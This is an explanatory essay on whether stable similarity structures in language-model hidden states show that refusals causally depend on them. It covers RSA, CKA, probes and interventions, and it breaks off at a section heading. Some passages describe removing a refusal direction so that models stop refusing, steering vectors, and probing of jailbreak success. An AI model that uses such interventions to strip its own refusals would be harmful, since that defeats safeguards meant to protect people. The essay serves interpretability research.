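# Whether a Stable Similarity Structure Shows That a Model's Refusals Depend on It

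## Similarity structures, refusals and what causal dependence means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that turn such a model into a chat assistant train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. To turn a prompt into a reply, the network computes a long series of vectors, which anyone with the model's weights can record. When researchers record these vectors for many prompts, they often find that those for harmful requests lie in one region and those for harmless requests in another. They may find much the same pattern when they reword or translate the prompts, or when they examine another layer or a related model.

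A similarity pattern can be too regular to be an accident, and can separate the prompts a model refuses from the ones it answers, even if the model doesn't use the pattern when it refuses. To show that refusals depend on the pattern, researchers have to change it while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the refusal goes away. Intervening in this way takes more work than measuring, and even a study that does both may intervene less than it measures. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which examines how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, analyses internal states in six models and intervenes on them in two.

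### Hidden states and the distances between them

A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. It starts as a fixed vector for the token. At each layer, an attention block adds a vector computed from the current and earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network adds another. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Many studies of refusal record the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply.

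A single hidden state means little to a human reader, so researchers look at how the states for different prompts stand to one another. They run the model on $N$ prompts, take one state $h_i$ per prompt, and measure the distance between every pair:

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_k (h_{ik} - h_{jk})^2}$$

The resulting table is the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a square, symmetric table with zeros down the diagonal, because each item is at zero distance from itself. The paper also lists alternatives to the Euclidean distance above, such as one minus the correlation between two patterns.

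A case small enough to do by hand helps here. Take four prompts: one harmful and one harmless prompt about chemistry, and one harmful and one harmless prompt about computing. Suppose a toy model holds just two numbers for each. The first number is 4 for chemistry and −4 for computing. The second is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. The toy model refuses whenever the second number is positive. Its dissimilarity matrix looks like this:

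| | Chemistry, harmful | Chemistry, harmless | Computing, harmful | Computing, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, harmful (4, 1) | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8.25 |
| Chemistry, harmless (4, −1) | 2 | 0 | 8.25 | 8 |
| Computing, harmful (−4, 1) | 8 | 8.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Computing, harmless (−4, −1) | 8.25 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Two prompts on the same topic are 2 apart. Two prompts on different topics are 8 apart if they are equally harmful and √68 (about 8.25) apart if they are not.

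Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two such tables. The analyst lists the entries on one side of the diagonal, $N(N-1)/2$ of them, does the same for the second table, and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{d^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{d^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation, which compares only the order in which the two tables rank the pairs. Correlating tables is a method from neuroscience, where comparing a brain region directly with a computer model would require a map from neurons to the model's units. The method needs no such map, as *Representational geometry* explains, so it also works for two language models with different numbers of units.

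The second table can also represent a hypothesis. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used RSA on language models in this way, with a table that marks which pairs of prompts illustrate the same concept. For the toy model, one hypothesis table might hold 0 for pairs on the same topic and 1 for all others, and another might hold 0 for pairs that are equally harmful and 1 for all others. Spearman's rank correlation between the toy model's matrix and the topic table is 0.87. With the harm table it is exactly 0, even though the model's refusals depend only on harm. This is because the topics lie 8 units apart and the harm levels only 2, so topic determines the order of the distances.

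Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does a similar job with one formula. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two sets of hidden states for the same prompts, with one row per prompt and with the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that the numerator equals what one gets by computing the dot product between every pair of examples in each set and then comparing the two tables of dot products. So CKA, too, compares similarity structures. *Under certain conditions* the two methods even coincide: *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites earlier work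 that equates linear CKA with a form of RSA on suitably rescaled matrices.

Rotating all the states together, or multiplying them all by one number, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes it, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They prove that an index unchanged by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to any two sets of states that have as many independent directions as there are examples. A language model's hidden state often has thousands of numbers and a set of test prompts may have a few hundred, so such an index could be useless here. But CKA's sensitivity to stretching also means that the directions in which the states vary most dominate the score. If the second number is set to zero in all four toy states, the toy model no longer refuses anything, yet CKA between the old states and the new ones is 4096/4104, or about 0.998.

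### Probes and refusal directions

RSA and CKA take in all the differences among a set of prompts at once, while a probe looks for one property. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as harmfulness, from hidden states. If it succeeds on new prompts, the states carry information about that property or something correlated with it. Probes became popular after 2017. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, points out that researchers often made claims from probes without testing those claims causally.

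A refusal direction is simpler still. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions, averaged them for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

In the toy model the harmful mean is (0, 1) and the harmless mean is (0, −1), which gives $r = (0, 2)$. The topics cancel, leaving the axis that was barely visible in the distance matrix. A real model gives one candidate direction for each layer and each token position after the instruction. Arditi and colleagues tested these candidates and chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and best produced them when added, with little change to the model's other behaviour. Their refusal direction has therefore already passed a causal test, unlike a bare difference of means, which some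 later writers also call a refusal direction.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses another recipe, subtracting the mean for prompts that the model answers from the mean for prompts that it refuses. If a model refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one, this groups the prompts exactly as sorting them by harmfulness would, and the data cannot be used to separate harmfulness from refusal. Separating them requires prompts on which they differ, such as a harmful request that the model answers or a harmless one that it declines. Here, "harm representation" means whatever in the hidden states distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, whether or not the model refuses. It is worth separating from refusal because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that states at the last token of the instruction cluster by harmfulness, while states a few tokens later,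 at the end of the chat template, cluster by whether the model refuses.

A model may also have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and finds that the directions are geometrically distinct, with those for safety refusals closer to each other than to those for refusals due to lack of ability.

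### What "stable" can mean

People call a similarity structure stable for different reasons. The least demanding is that it persists when the wording or format changes. If harmful and harmless prompts remain separated after paraphrasing, the separation does not come from a few telltale words.

Some stability across layers is a product of the model's architecture, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Each layer adds to the state it receives, and a pattern present at one layer carries over to the next unless something large enough cancels or outweighs it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) provides a careful check across layers, using 213 matched sets of four prompts to test whether refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a direction. Shared prompt templates might make any two states look alike, so the comparison includes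 control pairs. At every layer, the control pairs were more similar to each other than the refusal pairs were, which means that the templates alone do not explain the similarity of the refusals.

The same work covers three models and a version of each with further training in refusal, so "stability" can also mean stability across checkpoints, the versions of one model saved at different points in its training. Because a retrained model starts from the old weights, it may inherit much of its geometry, including parts that no longer have a function.

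*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) finds that in three models the refusal directions keep their orientation across languages, but harmful and harmless prompts separate more clearly in English than in other languages. One aspect of the structure is stable and another is not, so if a researcher reported only "stability", readers would not know which aspect was measured.

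A similarity structure can also be stable across separately trained models. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match up the layers of networks trained from different random starting points. A structure that appears in independently trained models probably comes partly from the data or the task, but all the models could form it without any of them using it to refuse.

All these comparisons vary the prompt, the place of measurement or the model. None alters a hidden state while holding the prompt fixed, and theory gives little help in inferring the effect of such a change from the comparisons. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) ask what similar geometry implies about similar function and reply, "Potentially, not very much". In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*,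 Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show that functionally equivalent representations can have different similarity matrices.

### Causal dependence

In one family of philosophical theories, causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). Statisticians write the same idea with the operator do(·). In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) call one variable a cause of another if the distribution of the second changes when someone sets the first to different values from outside. On this view, a refusal depends on an internal state if changing that state, with the prompt held fixed, changes whether the model refuses.

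Brain researchers can seldom set a chosen pattern of activity at will. With a neural network it is easy. One overwrites some of the numbers partway through the computation and lets the remaining layers run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats this as literally the same operation as an intervention in a causal model. Mueller and colleagues give the usual measure of the result, the indirect effect of an internal state $z$ on some score $m$ of the output for a prompt $x$:

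$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $z_1$ is the state's value in a normal run and $z_2$ is the value the experimenter substitutes. Let $m$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. For the toy model's harmful chemistry prompt, changing the second number from 1 to −1 gives an indirect effect of 1 − 0 = 1. Changing the first number from 4 to −4 gives 1 − 1 = 0, although it moves the state four times as far.

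*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) provides a real example of causal dependence in the sense just given. It isolates 13 cases in which a model refused a proposition stated outright but did not refuse it when the prompt first questioned and then reaffirmed it. The experiment left the unrefused prompt unchanged and added back, at layer 52, the remaining internal difference between the two versions. The model then refused in 12 of the 13 cases. However, the set is small and hand-picked, and the added difference spans 21 token positions, so the result shows that some part of that difference matters but does not show which part.

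"Cause" covers several relations that an experimenter needs to distinguish. A state is necessary for a refusal if the refusal disappears without it, and sufficient if adding it produces a refusal. Arditi and colleagues claim that their direction is both, since removing it lowers refusal rates on harmful prompts and adding it makes models refuse harmless ones. A state is a mediator if it carries the prompt's influence to the refusal. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) gives the example of weather, which affects whether people take an umbrella partly through the forecast. If the weather station is forced to forecast sun regardless of the actual weather, the weather can no longer affect people's choice through the forecast.

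Being necessary for a refusal, being sufficient for it, and carrying the prompt's influence are separate properties, and a state can have one without another. Some component might supply a constant that later layers need to produce any sensible text. Removing it would stop refusals along with everything else, so it is necessary, but it carries no information about the prompt. A vector that no ordinary prompt produces might trigger a refusal when an experimenter adds it, which makes it sufficient even though it plays no part in how the model normally refuses. If two components can each cause a refusal unaided, removing either one leaves the refusal in place, so neither is necessary even if both carry the prompt's influence.

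All of this requires a way to tell whether a reply is a refusal, and the choice of method can create or hide an effect. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This search counts a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal. It also counts gibberish as a non-refusal, so an intervention that merely breaks the model looks like one that removed the cause of its refusals. For that reason, they added a second score from a judge model, Llama Guard 2, which classifies each reply as safe or unsafe. Gibberish will usually be classified as safe, so a fall in refusals with no rise in unsafe replies is a warning sign that the intervention may have broken the model.

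Phrase lists also work poorly across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) instead uses a judge called WildGuard, which assesses whether the prompt is harmful and whether the reply refuses or complies. Judges also miss some cases, and cultures differ on which requests should be refused. The number of categories matters too. *Risk and Refusal* separates explicit refusals from refusals of any kind and excludes nonresponsive outputs from the comparison.

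### Three arrangements behind the same match

At least three causal arrangements would produce a perfect match between a similarity structure and a sound measure of refusal.

The structure may be a *driver*, meaning that the prompt produces the structure and later layers use it to produce a refusal. The toy model described above works this way because its refusals depend on the second number.

The structure may instead be a *by-product*, meaning that the prompt produces the structure and, by a separate route, the refusal (structure ← prompt → refusal). An example would be a toy model with the same four states whose last step does not use the second number and depends instead on some other trace of the prompt that nobody recorded.

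The structure may instead be a *record* of a decision made earlier in the network. That decision leads to the refusal and separately affects the states that the researcher measures (prompt → decision → refusal, with a side branch from decision → structure). In the toy version, an early layer computes the decision, passes it to the output, and also writes 1 or −1 into the second number, which no later step uses.

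The four states and the four replies are the same in all three arrangements. Any statistic computed from states and replies alone, including RSA, CKA and a probe's accuracy, is therefore also the same, and a larger sample of the same kind would not distinguish the arrangements. Weichwald and colleagues give the general rule for brain data: a feature of brain activity that varies with a later response is "only potentially a cause" of it, since a common cause of both would give the same result. That common cause is the prompt in the by-product arrangement and the early decision in the record arrangement.

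Their rules do justify half of the original inference, that the prompts cause the geometry. When the experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, a feature that varies with the stimulus is an effect of it. But if the harmful prompts also differ in topic, length or vocabulary, it is less certain which property of the prompts causes the geometry. Mueller and colleagues raise this worry about refusal itself, which might come from a concept of toxicity or from something superficial, such as the mention of a particular demographic group.

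An intervention can distinguish cases that the statistics cannot. Suppose we give the toy model the harmful chemistry prompt and set the second number to −1. The model will comply if the structure is a driver, but will still refuse if it is a by-product or a record. To tell a by-product from a record, the experimenter has to reverse the early decision, which changes a record but not a by-product.

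A real network may mix these arrangements, and geometry alone can mislead about which one is present. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studies a multilingual model whose middle layers detect harm similarly across languages, although its refusals are uneven across them. The change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal is almost perpendicular to the harm axis, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. The two directions could still belong to a single causal chain, because a network's layers can turn a small movement along one axis into a large movement along another. The near-right angle therefore doesn't establish that harm detection is a by-product, separate from the process that produces refusals.

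## What similarity measures can and cannot imply in theory

The toy model with four prompts has only eight numbers, so anyone can change part of it and work out by hand the effect on the distances and the refusals. Two small edits are enough to show that one can change without the other.

### Deleting the harm coordinate, or changing the weights that read it

Setting the second number to zero in all four states ended the toy model's refusals but left CKA at about 0.998. After this edit, both chemistry prompts have the state (4, 0) and both computing prompts have (−4, 0). The six distances between prompts change from 2, 8, 8.25, 8.25, 8 and 2 to 0, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 0. Pearson's correlation between the two lists, which takes the sizes of the distances into account, is about 0.999, while Spearman's rank correlation is 0.87. Someone who saw only the Pearson score would think the model had barely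 changed.

The score stays high because harm accounts for only 1/17, or about 6%, of the total variance among the states. The first number has a variance of 16, and the second, which represents harm, has a variance of 1. Spearman's correlation falls further than Pearson's because the edit makes all four distances between topics equal, where before they had two slightly different values. The new table is the topic table from the previous section multiplied by 8, which is why the figure of 0.87 appears again.

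The toy model's refusals can change even if its states keep their original values and only the step after them changes. In that last step, the model refuses if $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 > 0$, with weights $w = (0, 1)$. If the weights become (0, −1), the model answers both harmful prompts and refuses both harmless ones. If they become (1, 0), it refuses everything about chemistry and answers everything about computing. In both cases the six distances between states are unchanged, so RSA and CKA both equal 1.

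The explanation here has nothing to do with variance. The weights $w$ simply do not appear in the formula for either score. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves the point for RSA in general. If $K$ is the table of dot products between states, the squared distance between states $a$ and $b$ is

$$K_{aa} + K_{bb} - 2K_{ab}$$

so RSA depends on the two tables of dot products and on nothing else. Another distance measure calculated from the same states would not help.

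Deleting the coordinate would reduce the accuracy of a harmfulness probe from perfect to chance, but changing the weights would leave its accuracy unchanged, so the probe would not detect that change. This matters most when researchers compare two models, such as a chat model and a retrained copy, because a single model applies the same later weights to every prompt.

### Networks that give the same outputs from different states

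The toy model was built to make a point, and one might suspect that trained networks are better behaved. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the answer exactly for a network simple enough to allow it. The network has two layers of weights and no thresholds or other nonlinear steps:

$$h = W_1x, \qquad \hat y = W_2h$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h$ the hidden state and $\hat y$ the output. The analysis covers networks that have reached the lowest possible mean squared error on their training data and whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. It assumes nothing about the data's structure or the learning algorithm.

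Many pairs of weight matrices reach that lowest error. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged but changes each hidden state from $h$ to $Qh$. In the toy model, multiplying the second number in every state by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the refusals exactly the same, but the six distances become 20, 8, 21.5, 21.5, 8 and 20. Their correlation with the original distances is −0.38 by Pearson's measure and 0.50 by Spearman's.

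The full result allows still more freedom, because some variation in the inputs may be irrelevant to the task. For all the hidden states together, Braun and colleagues derive

$$H = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^{\mathsf T}X + \Gamma_1P_iX$$

The term $\sqrt{S}\,V^{\mathsf T}X$ contains the input information needed to produce the network's outputs, and $P_iX$ contains the information that isn't needed. $Q$ can be any matrix that preserves all the needed information. $\Gamma_1$ is almost unrestricted, since $W_2$ can cancel any irrelevant information it lets through. In one illustration, the network perfectly solves a task about a hierarchy of items, even though its hidden states for those items form the outline of an elephant.

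So two networks can compute the same function but have very different similarity structures. Networks with the same similarity structure can also compute entirely different functions if the layers after the measured ones differ, as happens when the toy model's weights change. When the researchers simulated random walks among the optimal solutions, RSA correlations involving these unrestricted networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones.

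Real networks do often develop hidden states that reflect their task, which calls for an explanation. Braun and colleagues looked for one in robustness to noise. Random noise in the inputs adds an error proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$. Only the product of the two matrices matters, and $Q$ cancels out of the product, so a network can be as robust as possible to input noise and still have almost any geometry. Good performance on new data doesn't fix the geometry either. Random noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is

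$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 + c\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples and $c$ is a constant. An error in $W_2$ does more damage when the hidden states are large, and an error in $W_1$ does more damage when $W_2$ is large. A network can no longer inflate one and shrink the other for free, and it pays for carrying irrelevant material. The solutions that minimise this loss all have the same similarity matrix, which depends only on the training data.

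Robustness to noise in the weights therefore restores the inference from the same function to the same geometry, but it doesn't fully restore the converse. The unique similarity matrix has the form $ONO^{\mathsf T}$, where $MNO^{\mathsf T}$ is a decomposition of the target outputs (restricted to patterns that the inputs can produce). It doesn't include $M$, which holds the directions of the outputs, so reversing the sign of every target leaves it unchanged. Two networks could therefore refuse exactly opposite prompts even if they had the same similarity matrix and were both as robust as possible.

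The result is also hard to apply to refusal because a chat model's task is to write a whole reply, which depends on the topic of the request at least as much as on how harmful it is. Even a similarity structure that perfectly reflected this task would mostly reflect things other than refusal.

No complete analysis exists for networks with nonlinear steps, but their hidden states can also change while their predictions stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until the states for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same labels for the entire training set. They also added units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These units contribute to every distance a researcher measures but cannot affect the output, so they are a pure case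 of the by-product arrangement. When the researchers added noise to the weights, networks with these extra units lost accuracy faster than the originals, as the linear theory would suggest.

Some theorists are more optimistic that a task tightly constrains the geometry. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues for strong alignment among minimal solutions to hard tasks, and proves that a near-perfect linear CKA guarantees a correspondingly close match after rotation and rescaling. But raw RSA and CKA scores can still change under transformations that make no difference to the task. Even a perfect match between two sets of states does not account for the later weights.

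### What a decoder could read from the states

If similarity scores say so little about what a network does, it is fair to ask what they do measure. Harvey and colleagues give a precise answer in terms of decoders, which are linear readouts that a researcher fits to the states. Suppose there are $M$ prompts, with centred states $X$ in one network and $Y$ in another, and a target $z$ that assigns a number to each prompt. The best weights for reading $z$ from $X$ are those that maximise

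$$\frac{1}{M}z^{\mathsf T}Xw - \frac{b}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards a readout that lines up with the target, and the second penalises large weights. The solution is $w^* = X^{\mathsf T}z/(Mb)$. If we fit a decoder $v^*$ to $Y$ in the same way, the dot product of the readouts $Xw^*$ and $Yv^*$ measures how well they agree for that target.

Harvey and colleagues then average this agreement over many targets, chosen so that the values on different prompts are uncorrelated and have equal variance. After normalisation the average is exactly linear CKA:

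$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw^*, Xw^*\rangle\ \mathbb{E}\langle Yv^*, Yv^*\rangle}}$$

This explains why deleting the second coordinate barely changed the toy model's CKA. When the original states are compared with themselves, the agreement about topic is 64², or 4,096, and the agreement about harm is 4², or 16 (leaving out a common factor). No other independent labelling of the four prompts adds anything. The deletion reduces the agreement about harm from 16 to 0 but leaves the agreement about topic at 4,096, so the average hardly changes even though the decoders for harm have gone from perfect agreement to none.

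Other penalties give other familiar measures. CKA penalises the size of the weights. Penalising the size of the readout instead gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which divides out the variance, so topic and harm count equally. If the deleted coordinate counts as a correlation of zero, the toy model's score falls to 0.5, compared with 0.998 for CKA. But Kornblith and colleagues showed that CCA, like some other measures, becomes uninformative when there are more dimensions than prompts. Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that, when vision networks are used as models of the brain, RSA underdetermines the mechanism because different similarity measures pick out different mechanisms.

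Harvey and colleagues also suggest that a fixed target may suit researchers with a particular hypothesis. For refusal, one could choose $z$ to mark which prompts are harmful and skip the average. That would keep topic from swamping harm, but it would not address the change of weights, because $w^*$ is the best decoder a researcher can fit and is calculated without the model's own weights. Inferring function from decoders requires a further premise, which Harvey and colleagues state explicitly, that whatever a linear decoder can extract from a layer is readily accessible to the layers just after it. The premise is plausible, but later layers may not use the information they can access.

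### Available information and used information

A newer result appears to contradict Braun and colleagues outright. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. Their definitions use conditional mutual information, written $I(A;B\mid C)$, which is the amount that $A$ adds to one's knowledge of $B$ when one already knows $C$. Two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ of an input $X$ are representationally similar if neither adds anything about the input to what the other provides:

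$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1) = I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2) = 0$$

They are functionally similar for a task $Y$ if the same holds with $Y$ in place of $X$.

If the input determines the correct answer to a task, any information about the answer is also information about the input. A representation that adds no information about the input therefore adds none about the answer. Almudévar and Ortega extend this result to restricted classes of decoders, such as linear maps, provided that composing two maps in the class gives another map in the class.

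They tested the idea on 58 trained vision models, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. They measured functional similarity by stitching, which means training a small map that feeds one network's states into another network's remaining layers, then checking how much accuracy remains. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of retaining more than 95% of the accuracy also approached 1. The converse did not hold, because many pairs worked well when stitched even though their representations were quite different. CKA and RSA closely tracked their own measure of representational similarity, with $R^2$ values of 0.937 and 0.912, though only in simple fully connected networks. The experiments included no Transformers, the type of network behind today's chat models.

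The apparent conflict comes from two meanings of "function". For Braun and colleagues, a network's function is the mapping it actually computes from inputs to outputs. Almudévar and Ortega ask what perfect task heads (the layers that turn a representation into an answer) could compute, and they state explicitly that the predictions of arbitrary heads need not agree. The toy model and its copy with weights (1, 0) have identical states, so under the second definition they are functionally similar for every task, including harm detection. Yet one refuses harmful requests and the other refuses chemistry requests. Stitching wouldn't reveal the difference either, because each set of weights would receive its usual states and produce its usual outputs.

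The theorem also does not apply to the deleted coordinate, but for a different reason. Its proof uses "similar" to mean perfectly equivalent, and the edited states are not perfectly equivalent to the originals. They score 16/17, or 0.94, on Almudévar and Ortega's continuous scale because they can no longer reproduce the second number. States with a high score below 1 can therefore have lost the information on which refusal depends.

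The decoder result and the usable-information result thus concern information that is *available* in the states, whereas causal dependence concerns information that the model's later layers *use*. Those layers can use only information that is available, but they need not use all of it. If a harmful and a harmless prompt lead to exactly the same internal state at some layer, the rest of the network must treat them alike. In a language model, the states must match at every token position, because later attention blocks can fetch information from earlier tokens, so finding no trace of harm at the last token doesn't show that it is missing from the others.

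### Why prominent features dominate the comparison

The toy model gives harm a small variance by construction. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested under controlled conditions whether important features can also have small variance in trained networks. They trained small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, and both had the same role, since each determined one output.

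Despite that equality, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one in the layer just before the output. Its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, while the network was learning the hard feature. A plot of the states along their two main directions of variation showed two clean clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which required at least four directions for above-chance accuracy.

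Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the hard feature, though faint, was causally active. They took the average difference in states between inputs with and without the feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answers about the hard feature without affecting its answers about the easy one, unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard feature took a smaller change than flipping the easy one because its two values were closer together. Ranking the features' importance by variance would have given the wrong order.

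A feature's share of the variance also depended on how common it was, with rare features taking up less. In Transformers, features that came earlier in the output tended to take up more. When the networks answered questions about sentences, the identity of a noun took up more than whether it was singular or plural. This may be relevant to refusal, because whether to refuse is close to a yes-or-no matter, while the subject of a request can be almost anything. The order in which features were learned also mattered, and companies usually train refusal after a model has learned language. But these biases were not universal. One family of image networks favoured shape over colour even though shape was harder to learn, and some combinations of training settings slightly favoured hard features. Finding out how much variance harm or refusal occupies in a given language model therefore requires measuring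 it in that model.

RSA can understate how much two systems' task-relevant computations have in common. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on different pairs of features and found that two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums looked less alike than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results. In a simulation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), RSA soon levelled off as the task-relevant parts of two systems became more correlated, because shared but irrelevant variation overshadowed them. The paper's alternative measure compares only the dimensions relevant to the task, so the researcher must know the task in advance.

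### When the prompts create the match

The choice of test items can produce a high similarity score even when two systems work differently. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed two systems whose workings they knew completely. Both took in objects represented as points in a two-dimensional space. In one system, the similarity of two objects depended on the distance between their points, while in the other it depended only on the angle between them, as seen from the origin. In a set of birds and bicycles, objects that were far apart also lay at different angles, so the two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated. In a set of dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle did not vary together, and the correlation between the tables was low.

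Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading match a "mimic effect" and its dependence on the test items a "modulation effect". Both arise from what they call second-order confounds. An ordinary confound is a property that correlates with the one of interest, as length might correlate with harmfulness. In a second-order confound, the *distances* between items on one property correlate with their distances on another. Two systems can then respond to different properties and still represent the same items as similar.

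This could happen with refusals. Suppose a researcher tests the toy model with several harmful prompts, all about chemistry, and several harmless ones, all about computing. The hypothesis tables for topic and harm are then identical, so any model that separates topics will also seem to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly. In the original set of four prompts, where each topic has one harmful and one harmless request, the two tables correlate at −0.5 and are easy to tell apart. Repeating the confounded test on more prompts of the same kind, or on more models, would give a very stable result but would not correct the mistake.

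*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a paper on image networks and the brain, proposes manipulating the test images to remove the confounds. Matched prompts do the same for language models, but they can't show whether a model's later layers use the geometry.

### Many runs and one refusal

Even with perfect prompts and a measure that gave harm its due weight, the distances in a dissimilarity matrix could not be what makes a model refuse. Each distance relates two runs of the model, one on each of two prompts, but a refusal happens in a single run. While the model processes a request about chemistry, its states for the researcher's other prompts are not present anywhere in the computation. Whether it refuses depends on its state for that request and the weights that act on that state.

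In the toy model, adding 2 to the second number in all four states changes what the model refuses without changing any distance between the states. The harmful prompts now have a second number of 3 and the harmless ones have 1, and since both are positive, the model refuses everything. RSA between the original and shifted states is 1, and so is CKA, which subtracts the mean before comparing. This edit is a simple form of steering, in which a researcher adds the same vector to every prompt's state. The distances between states at the layer where the vector is added cannot reveal the change.

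A change to a single prompt's representation can also leave the similarity structure looking stable. With 200 prompts there are 19,900 distances, and only 199 of them, or 1%, involve any given prompt. The structure can look stable even with the toy model's four prompts, where half the distances involve the harmful chemistry request. Changing that request's second number from 1 to −1 makes the model answer it instead of refusing, but the old and new distances still correlate at 0.98.

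Researchers can still use a similarity structure to find candidate causes if they restate it as a claim about something that exists within one run. For example, "harmful and harmless prompts lie apart" has to become a claim about a particular layer, token position and direction, such as "on this prompt, the second number is 1, and the model would comply if it were −1". Experiments that measure both similarity and causal effect in language models test whether candidates found this way are causes.

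## Observed refusal geometry and how well it predicts behaviour

Elephant-shaped hidden states and reversed weights prove that geometry can fail to predict behaviour, but ordinary training might rarely cause this. In released chat models, the geometry of refusal predicts behaviour rather well, and anyone who doubts that the models use it has to explain why.

### Why the pattern is unlikely to be an accident

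The argument that refusals depend on the separation between harmful and harmless prompts works by elimination. If the separation were noise, it would not persist on new prompts, and if it came from a few telltale words, it would disappear when the prompts were reworded. If it were unrelated to refusing, it would not track which prompts a model refuses or which models refuse more.

Within a model, hidden states can predict behaviour very well. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) studies jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A probe on the hidden state of the last input token, just before the reply begins, separated successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976 across layers. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5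 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper does not claim that the model uses the information the probe detects.

The geometry also changes during fine-tuning, when a finished model is trained further on new data. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three models during fine-tuning and found that it drifted gradually in all of them, fastest at the start. The paper's "guess" is that this drift is one reason for the loss of safety.

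Theory adds some support. Braun and colleagues showed that noise in the weights puts a network at a disadvantage if it represents information its task doesn't need. By that reasoning, a distinction that survives long training is probably useful to the model, though not necessarily for refusing. A model that complies with a dangerous request may still need to detect the danger, if only to write its reply in the right tone.

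Together, these points make coincidence a poor explanation, but they don't establish what kind of causal connection links the geometry to refusal. The strongest predictive evidence, which compares whole models, doesn't establish this either.

### How the Refusal Alignment Score works

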